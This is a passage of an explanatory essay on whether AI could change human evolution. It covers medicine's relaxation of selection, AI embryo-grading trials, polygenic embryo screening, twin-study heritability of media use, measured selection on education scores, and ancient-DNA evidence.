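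Maxwell's better objection is that fitness depends on the environment. Type 1 diabetes was once fatal in childhood, but people who have it can now expect to have nearly as many children as anyone else. Variants that contribute to it may become more common, but fitness need not fall while insulin is available. The 1% therefore measures how much worse people would do if they lost modern medicine. Lynch's remaining worry is that the cost of treatment will keep rising, though AI could reduce it.

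The change would also be very slow for any one mutation. A harmful variant's long-run frequency is roughly its mutation rate divided by the strength of selection against it. If medicine reduces a 1% disadvantage to 0.1%, the variant eventually becomes ten times as common, but getting halfway there takes about 700 generations, or nearly 20,000 years.

Roth and Wakeley doubt that selection has stopped. They point out that 30–40% of conceptions end in miscarriage, at least half of them because of genetic abnormalities. The share of American women aged 40–44 without children also rose from 10% in 1976 to 18% in 2008, which leaves plenty of variation in family size. But miscarriage mostly removes severe abnormalities, while Lynch is concerned with mild ones. Childlessness removes harmful mutations only if people who carry more of them are more likely to be childless. Lynch did not recommend eugenic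 policies, but Roth and Wakeley criticise him for not discussing how similar warnings from leading geneticists in the 1920s and 1930s led to them.

Matheson, Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance*, put the number of new harmful mutations at 2–10 per person, compared with one in Lynch's cautious estimate. In their simulations, a smaller number of helpful mutations with larger effects made up for the damage. Raising the overall mutation rate by 10% cut the time fitness took to rise by 10% from 151 generations to 127. This is a good answer to worries about older fathers, who pass on more mutations, but it does not settle the question about medicine, because selection in the simulations stayed at full strength.

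Nobody has yet directly measured a decline of this kind in people. *Cancer incidence increasing globally* argues that relaxed selection has contributed to the worldwide rise in cancer, but most cancers appear at ages when selection against them was never strong. *Relaxed selection and mutation accumulation are best studied empirically* (Arslan, Willführ and colleagues, 2018) argues for measurement, and Lynch also calls for standardised measurements across generations.

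However large the effect is, AI can add only a little to it in rich countries, where 98% of people already survive long enough to have children. Medicine had relaxed most of the selection from early death there before AI arrived.

### Grading embryos by their appearance

AI can influence which people are born most directly through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises eggs in a laboratory and transfers an embryo to the womb about five days later. If there are several embryos, someone has to choose which one to transfer. Software can grade images of the embryos to find the one most likely to result in a pregnancy. It can also compare their genes to predict what the children would be like.

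*Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF* (Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues, 2024) tested automated embryo selection in 1,066 women at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe. A program called iDAScore chose the embryo from time-lapse images for half of the women, and embryologists chose by a standard grading scheme for the other half. The trial aimed to show that the program's pregnancy rate was no more than 5 percentage points lower than the embryologists' rate.

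A randomized IVF trial did not show that an AI program chose embryos about as well as embryologists did. The clinical pregnancy rate was 46.5% with AI and 48.2% without, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 7.7 points worse with AI to 4.3 points better. The live birth rates were 39.8% and 43.5%, a difference that could also be due to chance. The program was clearly faster, taking 21 seconds compared with 208 for embryologists.

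A newer trial, LOTUS, at seven American clinics, used a different program that grades single images. Pregnancy rates were 72.9% with AI and 68.0% without, which showed that AI was not meaningfully worse. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization*, a 2026 review, suggests that the trials' results differed because of their software, equipment, comparison groups and patients. Neither trial established that AI leads to more pregnancies.

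The software can change who is born even if it doesn't lead to more pregnancies. In the AI group of the Illingworth trial, the program and the standard scheme ranked the same embryo highest for 65.8% of women. For the other third, the program ranked a different embryo first. *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* points out that when a clinic freezes the embryos and transfers them one at a time, grading changes only their order, not how many would eventually lead to births. But parents who want one child usually stop after the first birth, so the order determines which child they have.

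Choosing embryos with grading software would cause genetic selection only if the features the software looks for were linked to heritable traits. An embryo that grows quickly in a dish will not necessarily become a taller or calmer adult. If better grading raised success rates, the more predictable effect would be that more people with fertility problems had children, which would weaken selection against any genes that contributed to those problems.

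### Choosing embryos by their genes

Genetic screening can act directly on a chosen trait and is most powerful against single-gene diseases. Lynch considers a variant that normally lowers fitness by 1%. If clinics screened 20% of the population and parents rejected every embryo with the variant, selection against it would be about 21 times as strong. The variant's frequency would eventually fall to about 1/21 of its original level, with half of that decline in about three generations. If clinics screened only one birth in 1,000, the frequency would fall by just 9%, and half of that decline would take about 1,800 years.

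Companies predict an embryo's height, intelligence and risk of most common diseases with a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The calculation is often simple statistics rather than advanced AI, but software still ranks the embryos, and parents may follow its ranking.

The benefit depends on how parents use the score. *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, 2021) found that rejecting only embryos with very high risk scores reduces risk only slightly, while choosing the embryo with the lowest score can reduce it much more. Suppose 1% of people develop a disease, and the score explains 7% of the differences in underlying risk. On the standard model of such diseases, choosing the lowest-scoring of five embryos would halve the average risk to about 0.5%, preventing only about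 one case per 200 births. *What's the use?*, an accompanying commentary by Fletcher, Wu and Lu (2021), concludes that such screening has few benefits.

For a trait such as height, the expected gain over an average embryo, in standard deviations, is

gain = i × √(r²/2)

where r² is the share of the differences in the trait that the score explains, and i is how far the best of several embryos is likely to be above their average. For five embryos, i is 1.16, and for ten it is 1.54. The formula halves r² because embryos from the same parents differ less than unrelated people do. If a score explains 10% of the differences, choosing the best of five embryos gives a gain of 0.26 standard deviations, equal to about 4 IQ points or 1.8 centimetres of height.

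Companies advertise larger differences. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) reports that the American company's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, and that professional organisations question its accuracy. If this is the gap between the highest and lowest embryos, the best would be only about 7 points above the average and, by the formula, the score would have to explain about 19% of the differences in IQ.

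The gain is smaller still when transfers fail. About 42% of the women in the Illingworth trial had a live birth from their first transfer. If every transfer had that chance of success and parents with five embryos transferred them in ranked order until one was born, the expected gain would fall from 0.26 to about 0.12. Scores also predict best for people similar to those in the studies used to build them, as *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* explains, so families from other backgrounds would gain less.

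Parents in some countries can already buy genetic screening of their embryos. In December 2026, CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* reported that Nucleus offers to screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and to predict height, body mass index, eye colour and intelligence. Porneso's *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (2026) reports that professional organisations have called such companies' promises premature and reckless. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, describes polygenic screening as experimental and notes that most of the data come from models rather than children.

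Regulation differs between countries. British law, which Parliament last overhauled in 2008, limits embryo testing to abnormalities that carry a significant risk of serious disability or illness. *Embryo testing* (Willows, 2026) introduces an article in which Dusko Ilic asks where the line should be now that tests can reveal more than is clinically useful.

### How much embryo choice could change a population

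Embryo choice can change a population even if families who use it have no more children than anyone else, because an embryo that is never transferred leaves no descendants. Children also don't have to inherit their parents' use of the technology. It is enough for some parents in every generation to keep choosing in the same direction. The shift in the population's average is simply

shift per generation = gain per screened birth × share of births screened

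There is no need to multiply by heritability, because the gain is already genetic.

Suppose that in one birth out of 1,000, parents choose the best of five embryos for height, with a gain of 0.26 standard deviations. In a country where IVF accounts for 3% of births, that would be one IVF baby in 30, probably more than any country screens today. Average height would rise by 0.00026 standard deviations per generation, or about a fiftieth of a millimetre. After ten generations, or 280 years, people would be about a fifth of a millimetre taller on average.

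The table compares this with ordinary selection. The fairly strong selection in the height example moved the average by 0.03 standard deviations per generation, and the weaker selection on attention control moved that trait's average by 0.003.

| Assumption | Gain per screened birth | Shift if 0.1% of births are screened | Share of births needed to match weaker selection | Share needed to match fairly strong selection |
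|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score explains 5%, five embryos | 0.18 | 0.00018 | 1.6% | 16% |
| Score explains 10%, five embryos | 0.26 | 0.00026 | 1.2% | 12% |
| Score explains 10%, ten embryos | 0.34 | 0.00034 | 0.9% | 9% |
| Company's projection, ten embryos | 0.48 | 0.00048 | 0.6% | 6% |

Embryo choice could therefore have a larger effect than weak selection if most IVF patients in a rich country used it for the same trait. To have a larger effect than fairly strong selection, it would have to spread well beyond people who now need IVF. If transfers failed as often as in the trial, the required shares would more than double for families with five embryos.

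Parents are also unlikely to all choose the same trait. If a third of them chose height, a third intelligence and a third a healthy heart, each trait would shift only a third as much as if they all chose it. Disease prevention would probably be the most popular aim. In an American survey, *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, 77% to 81% of people approved of screening for cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's disease. But approving of screening is much easier than going through IVF, especially for couples who can conceive without it.

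Wider use would increase the effect more than better prediction would. Doubling the share of births screened doubles the shift, while doubling the share of differences that a score explains raises it by 41%, and going from five embryos to ten raises it by 32%. AI might therefore matter most by making IVF cheaper and easier, as automatic grading already does on a small scale by saving time. The effect could be much larger in one community than in a whole country. If parents in a wealthy district screened 20% of births for the same trait, with a gain of 0.26 standard deviations per screened birth, the district's average would shift by 0.05 standard deviations per generation, although the difference would shrink as people moved away and married outsiders.

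## Would differences in AI use be inherited, and how fast could genes respond?

Embryo choice changes a population's genes directly. AI's other effects on births and survival change them only if children inherit the traits that gave their parents larger or smaller families. Nobody has followed AI users across generations, so the best evidence on inheritance comes from studies of twins' use of older technologies, and the best evidence on how fast genes respond comes from studies of selection that do not involve AI.

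### Twins and time online

Twin studies compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with non-identical twins, who on average share half of the genes that differ between people. If both kinds of twin grow up in equally similar surroundings, any extra resemblance between identical twins should come from their genes. In *Gene-environment correlations and genetic confounding*, a study of British twins, general media use correlated at 0.49 between identical twins and 0.23 between non-identical twins. Doubling the 0.26 difference gives a rough heritability of 52%, and the study's full model gave 49%.

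Ayorech, von Stumm and colleagues (2017) studied British 16-year-old twins in *Personalized Media*, with about 2,600 pairs for websites and gaming and 4,333 pairs for Facebook. Sametoğlu, Pelt and Bartels (2025) studied 6,492 Dutch twins aged 16 to 89 in *The Association Between Frequency of Social Media Use, Wellbeing, and Depressive Symptoms*. The psychology news site PsyPost gives their results for each measure.

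| Study | Kind of use | Heritability |
|---|---|---|
| Ayorech and colleagues | Online gaming | 39% |
| | Entertainment websites | 37% |
| | Educational websites | 34% |
| | Facebook | 24% |
| *Gene-environment correlations and genetic confounding* | General media use | 49% |
| | Problematic media use | 43% |
| Sametoğlu and colleagues | Time on social media | 72% |
| | Frequency of posting | 54% |
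| | Number of accounts | 32% |

The three Dutch figures are uncertain because the sample had only 445 complete pairs of non-identical twins. No twin study of AI use itself seems to exist yet. If AI use resembles other online habits, its heritability could be from about a quarter to nearly three quarters. It might be lower for AI use at work, where the employer often chooses the software.

Genes presumably influence internet use through general traits such as sociability, so a heritability of 40% does not mean that anyone has genes for going online. British teenagers could differ genetically in their liking for Facebook even though no earlier generation of their families had used it. York, who found genetic influence on social media use in an earlier twin study, said in Medical Xpress (2017) that "There is no 'social media gene'" and that twin surveys leave the path from genes to behaviour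 in a "black box".

Sametoğlu and colleagues found that some of the genetic influences on social media use overlap with those on anxiety and depression, with genetic correlations of 0.10 to 0.23. If selection favoured heavy use of a similar technology, it would also slightly favour variants that make people anxious or depressed, unless those variants reduced births in some other way.

Growing up in the same home had little effect on online media use. Ayorech and colleagues found that it accounted for less than 10% of the differences in gaming and website use, though for 20% of those in Facebook use. *Gene-environment correlations and genetic confounding* found no effect of the shared home. This is evidence against children picking up their parents' level of AI use through upbringing. But nearly 90% of British households had internet access by then, so the studies compared families who mostly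 lived by similar rules. An Amish ban on phones makes brothers and sisters very alike in their phone use, but the effect of such a ban would hardly show up in a sample of ordinary British homes. The shared home would also matter far more if parents had to copy their AI devices for their children, as Rainey imagines.

Identical twins may also have more friends in common than non-identical twins. If friends influence how much people use a technology, heritability estimates from twin studies will include some of that influence and be too high. This is a particular concern with social media, which people use mainly to interact with others.

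### When everyone has access

Selection on AI integration weakens as nearly everyone becomes integrated. The heritability of integration may rise at the same time, because unequal access no longer adds to the differences between people. For this reason, Ayorech and colleagues predict that later studies of online media use will find higher heritability.

Higher heritability would not necessarily speed up the genetic response. Suppose daily hours of AI use have a variance of 10, of which genes contribute 2, access 5 and everything else 3, so heritability is 0.2. If each extra hour of daily use raises relative fitness by 2%, the selection differential is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 hours. Selection then raises average use by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 hours per generation. If everyone gains access, the variance falls to 5 and heritability doubles to 0.4, but the selection differential halves to 0.1 hours, so selection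 still raises average use by 0.04 hours per generation.

The genetic response would speed up only if wider access increased the influence of genes on AI use. This could happen, because a curious person without an internet connection can't use AI. But genetic influence does not always grow as opportunities spread. Conley, Laidley and colleagues (2016), in *Changing Polygenic Penetrance on Phenotypes in the 20th Century*, tested how well genetic scores predicted the traits of Americans born in different decades. Over the century, the scores became better at predicting height and body mass index but worse at predicting education and heart disease, while their accuracy for depression stayed about the same.

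People with the same access to AI can still differ in the quality of service they get, how far they trust its answers and how much they rely on it. These differences may already be large. MIT Media Lab's *ChatGPT may be making us lonelier* describes research on millions of ChatGPT interactions, which found that only a small number of users turn to the chatbot for emotional support, and that they are among its heaviest users. The heaviest users were also the loneliest, though the research could not establish whether the chatbot caused the loneliness.

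If the best AI services stay expensive, children will inherit access to them mainly through their parents' money. Trust in AI and reliance on it probably depend more on temperament, so genes are more likely to influence them. Selection on reliance could therefore continue even after everyone had a chatbot, if heavy and light users of the same product had different numbers of children.

### Selection in Iceland, the United States and Britain

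Geneticists can measure selection in living people by calculating polygenic scores from their DNA and comparing the scores with the number of children each person has. If people with high scores have fewer children, the average score will fall in the next generation.

The clearest case is education in Iceland. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) calculated a genetic score for educational attainment for 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. Women with a score one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, and men had 0.054 fewer. Mothers also had their first child 0.59 years later for each standard deviation increase in score.

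From these differences in births, Kong and colleagues calculated that the average score should fall by 0.0104 standard deviations per decade. They also compared people born in different years and measured a fall of 0.0122 per decade among those born since 1940, close to the prediction. They gave less weight to older people because people with higher scores tend to live longer, so the survivors from early decades have a higher average score than their whole generation had.

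Icelandic mothers in the study were 27.5 years old on average when their children were born, and fathers were 30, so the score fell by about 0.03 standard deviations per generation. This is as fast as the response to fairly strong selection in the height example. But the score explains only 3.74% of the differences in how long Icelanders spend in education, so the measured decline would shorten the average person's schooling by about a week per generation.

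The total genetic effect is probably larger, because the score misses most of the relevant variants. If genes account for 30% of the differences in education, and the missing variants affect births in the same way as the measured ones, the loss would be about two months of schooling per generation. *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States* (Beauchamp, 2016) estimated a loss of about a month and a half among Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. Both losses are tiny compared with the increase in actual schooling over the same period. Beauchamp warns against projecting the American estimate beyond one generation.

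Nearly all of the selection in Iceland came from early births. When Kong and colleagues left out the 18% of children born to mothers aged 21 or younger, women's scores were no longer related to their number of children. Women with higher scores had fewer children between 22 and 30, but had enough more after 30 to make up the difference.

The iPhone apparently reduced births most among women under 25. If AI also reduces early births, whether through advice, entertainment or information about contraception, it could weaken, or perhaps even reverse, one of the best-documented selection pressures on people today.

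Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, found a similar pattern in Britain. They calculated 33 polygenic scores for 409,629 people and compared the scores with family size among the 348,595 who were old enough to have had most of their children. The link with family size was statistically significant for 23 of the scores. People whose scores predicted higher earnings, more education or better health generally had fewer children. Over 30 years of births, several average scores rose or fell by around 5% of a standard deviation, though migration and differences in who volunteered for the study could have caused some of this.

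In Britain, selection on a typical score was about seven times as strong in the lowest income group as in the highest, and about three and a half times as strong among the least educated as among the most educated. It was also stronger among people without a live-in partner. Among women who had their first child at 22 or later, selection was in the opposite direction.

The researchers explain this by two opposing effects of higher pay on family size. Parents have more money to raise children, but they also lose more earnings when they spend time caring for them. In the researchers' model, the second effect is stronger for people on low incomes and for single parents, while the two roughly balance for people on higher incomes. AI that raised wages could therefore cause selection in one part of society and hardly any in another, a difference that the national average would mostly hide.

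Hugh-Jones and Edwards (2024) found only partial support for this explanation in *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans*. They compared three generations using the numbers of siblings, children and grandchildren of 8,827 white Americans. Selection tended to be stronger among people who had low incomes or were unmarried, but it was not clearly stronger among younger parents or less educated people. In all three generations, scores associated with less education tended to correlate with larger families.

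### Why observed behaviour can mislead

Predicting genetic change from how family size varies with AI use might give the wrong direction. In Iceland, men had 0.006 more children for each extra year of education, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Applying the breeder's equation to men's schooling would therefore have predicted almost no change in the average genetic score for education, or a small rise. Yet men with higher scores had fewer children, which contributed to a decline in the average.

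Education depends on money, luck and opportunity as well as genes, and those other causes can affect family size differently than genes do. Similarly, if prosperous men could afford both better AI and more children, AI users would have larger families. But if the genes that make people keen on AI also made them postpone having children, those genes would become rarer. To detect this, researchers would need DNA or family records as well as a survey of AI use.

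Education also affects men's and women's families differently in several countries. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* confirms this for Estonia and cites similar findings from the Nordic countries. Sons and daughters inherit most of the same genes, so selection on men can cancel much of the selection on women. If heavy AI use helped men become fathers but led women to postpone motherhood, the genetic response could be close to zero even if both effects were large.

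### Disputes over polygenic scores

Most disagreement about these studies concerns what polygenic scores measure. Researchers build the scores by looking for variants that are more common in people with, for example, more education. Some of those variants may directly affect how people learn, while others may be more common in families or regions that offer better schooling. Parents' genes can also affect a child through the home the parents create, and people with similar education tend to marry each other, which makes the variants' effects look larger than they are.

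Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui accept that these problems can inflate a score's apparent effect, but do not expect them to alter its association with the number of children. This is a reasonable defence of their main result, because if people with certain variants have fewer children, those variants become rarer whatever effects the variants have. The problems are more serious for predicting how the trait itself will change.

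Another weak point is the scaling up from measured variants to all variants, which in Iceland multiplies the estimated effect on schooling by about eight. Kong and colleagues checked their method with a weaker score that explained 2.52% of the differences in education instead of 3.74%. They correctly predicted that the better score would show a decline 1.22 times as fast. But the gap between those two scores is small compared with the gap between 3.74% and the 30% assumed for all variants.

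Hugh-Jones and Edwards made a similar correction for cognitive performance and estimated, in what they call a guess, a genetic decline of 0.055 standard deviations per generation, which would lower average test results by about 0.6 IQ points. IQ scores rose by about 3 points per decade between 1932 and 1978, according to a meta-analysis that Kong and colleagues cite, because of changes in people's surroundings. Even if the guess is right, these changes were raising scores more than ten times as fast as genetic changes were lowering them.

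Volunteers for genetic studies can also be unrepresentative. When Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui weighted their sample to resemble the British population, the estimated effects grew by 48% on average. They conclude that it is probably too early to say whether present-day selection is changing average traits enough to matter.

### Ten thousand years of selection

Ancient DNA can show whether selection has had lasting effects. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East alongside 6,438 modern ones. Migration can make a variant more common without selection, so the researchers first predicted each person's variants from their genetic similarity to everyone else. They then tested whether knowing when the person lived improved the prediction. A variant that kept becoming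 more common, or less common, in many places at once was probably under selection.

They found 479 places in the genome where the probability of selection was above 99%. Earlier studies of this kind had found no more than 21. With a looser standard, under which about half the findings would be false, they estimate more than 3,800 separate cases. This is strong evidence that farming, towns and states did not stop human evolution. Brouillette reports that selection was more intense in the past 5,000 years than in the previous 5,000.

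Selection was common but generally slow, with a median strength of 0.86%. If each copy of a variant gave an advantage of that size, the variant would take about 280 generations, or 7,800 years, to go from 1% to 10% of the population. Selection in a consistent direction accounted for only about 2% of all changes in how common variants were, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Natural selection is accelerating, massive DNA study finds*. Migration, mixing between populations and chance accounted for most of the rest.

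Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, analyzed DNA from 7,244 people from five regions of the world and found far fewer cases of selection. They counted 31, of which 24 were in Europe. They attribute most of the difference between such studies to how strictly each one defines a finding. Their test would miss about half of the European variants with an advantage of 2%, and so most of those with an advantage below 1%. The two counts are therefore compatible, although Akbari and colleagues could confirm only 18 of 38 findings from earlier work.

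Evidence of selection is weakest for mental and behavioural traits, the ones through which AI is most likely to affect births. In the Harvard study, variants under strong selection were three to eight times as likely as comparable variants to affect blood, immunity or inflammation, but not clearly more likely to affect mental health or behaviour. This may be because behaviour depends on so many variants that selection changes the frequency of each one too little to detect.

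Polygenic scores can combine those small changes. Akbari and colleagues report that some scores have shifted by around one standard deviation over the past ten thousand years. For example, scores that now predict body fat and schizophrenia fell, while scores that now predict cognitive performance rose. But they warn that researchers calibrated these scores in industrial societies, and what the same variants did for people in the past is unclear. A variant that now helps people pass exams might once have helped them survive infections. Colbran and colleagues add that ancestry differences within the samples used to build a score can create false signs of selection. To avoid this, they used scores from European samples to test only populations outside Europe.

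A shift of one standard deviation in ten thousand years is about 0.003 standard deviations per generation. Iceland's education score is falling ten times as fast, a rate at which it would fall by one standard deviation in less than 1,000 years. The comparison is rough because the scores differ, but it suggests such rapid trends are either unusual or short-lived.

### Two groups with slightly different families

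The importance of how children inherit a trait is easiest to see in a simple case. Suppose half of a population is integrated with AI and has 2.1 surviving children each, while the other half has 2.0. If children always do as their parents did, the integrated share in the next generation is

2.1/(2.1 + 2.0) = 51.2%

Suppose integration is inherited only through genes, with a heritability of 0.3, which is within the range for online media use. The selection differential is about 0.024 standard deviations, so the average moves by 0.3 × 0.024, or about 0.007 standard deviations. The integrated share rises to only 50.4%.

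If the gap in family size is much larger, with integrated people having three children each and others having one, copying raises the share to 75%. Genetic inheritance raises it to 57.5%, because the selection differential is 0.5 standard deviations and the average moves by 0.15 standard deviations. The table assumes that the gap and the heritability stay the same for five generations, or 140 years.

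| Children per integrated person and per other person | How children inherit integration | Integrated share after one generation | After five generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.0 | Always copy parents | 51.2% | 56.1% |
| 2.1 and 2.0 | Genes, h² = 0.3 | 50.4% | 51.8% |
| 3 and 1 | Always copy parents | 75% | 99.6% |
| 3 and 1 | Genes, h² = 0.3 | 57.5% | 80% |

It is unrealistic to assume that children always copy their parents' use of something as easy to take up as a chatbot. Suppose that 20% of the children of non-integrated parents become integrated, while 5% of the children of integrated parents become non-integrated. In the small-gap case, the integrated share then rises to 58.4% in one generation. It would have risen to 57.5% even if both groups had the same number of children, so the difference in family size adds less than one percentage point.

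Microsoft's estimate of the share of working-age people who use AI rose by 1.5 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026. That is more than the small gap in family size would produce in a generation, even if every child copied their parents' use. While uptake is this fast, surveys of AI use will be almost useless for detecting selection. The effect of family size would become visible only if use levelled off or the gap was very large, as it is between the Amish and their neighbours.

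### Pressures that change direction

Genes respond once per generation, or every 25 to 30 years, while AI systems change within months. If a developer replaced its main model every six months, a child born today would live through more than 50 models before reaching the average age of parenthood in Iceland. Trusting one model might be an advantage, but the next might make so many mistakes that sceptics do better.

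Quick reversals in selection mostly cancel out before they can affect genes. A woman can have children over roughly 30 years, so if AI alternately favoured trusting and sceptical people for five years at a time, most women would live through several periods of each. Their total number of children would reflect the average effect, which might favour neither temperament.

Slower reversals in the direction of selection can undo genetic change that has already happened. Suppose selection is fairly strong and moves a trait by 0.03 standard deviations per generation. If the direction stayed constant, the trait would move by 0.3 standard deviations in ten generations. If the direction were random in each generation, the trait would typically move by only about 0.1, in either direction.

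Ancient DNA contains clear examples of reversal. Besides the tuberculosis variant, Akbari and colleagues describe a variant that increases the risk of multiple sclerosis. It rose from almost nothing to about 16% of the population between 6,000 and 2,000 years ago and has since become less common. Another variant, which can cause a dangerous build-up of iron, rose from 1% to 5% over about 3,000 years and then fell slightly. New diseases may explain some of these reversals. But each rise lasted more than a hundred generations, far longer than any AI product is likely to last.

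The trend in Iceland could also reverse. Kong and colleagues expect its strength and direction to change with social conditions, and they reason that variants linked to education must once have been an advantage. A commentator on the study, quoted by Progress Educational Trust, said that evolution needs something to happen consistently over many generations.

Rainey would answer that the infrastructure can last while its versions change. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, people's success becomes tied to that infrastructure rather than to any one model. People who handle AI well might therefore have an advantage for centuries, just as people who read well have benefited from thousands of different books.

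Schooling is a good precedent for steady selection under changing conditions. During the twentieth century, schools changed their buildings, subjects and teaching methods many times, and the contraceptive pill and the welfare state were introduced. Yet Hugh-Jones and Edwards found selection against education-related variants in all three generations they studied. Long education kept delaying parenthood, whatever schools taught. AI could have a similarly steady effect if every version took up people's evenings or encouraged them to put their careers first.

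Selection caused by a technology can also fade while people keep using the technology, as happened with dairy farming. Colbran and colleagues find that selection in Europe for digesting milk as an adult was strong only until about 100 generations ago and then faded, although people went on drinking milk. Selection can fade in this way if other foods, better medicine or new habits remove the disadvantage of not using a technology well.

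Rainey's argument therefore requires more than an AI infrastructure that lasts for centuries. Successive versions of that infrastructure would also have to keep affecting births in the same direction, and people would have to fail to find a way around the effect. Even if the effect continued for three generations, as it did with schooling, fairly strong selection would raise average suitability for living with AI by only 0.09 standard deviations. The average person would then be more suited to living with AI than about 54% of people at the start.
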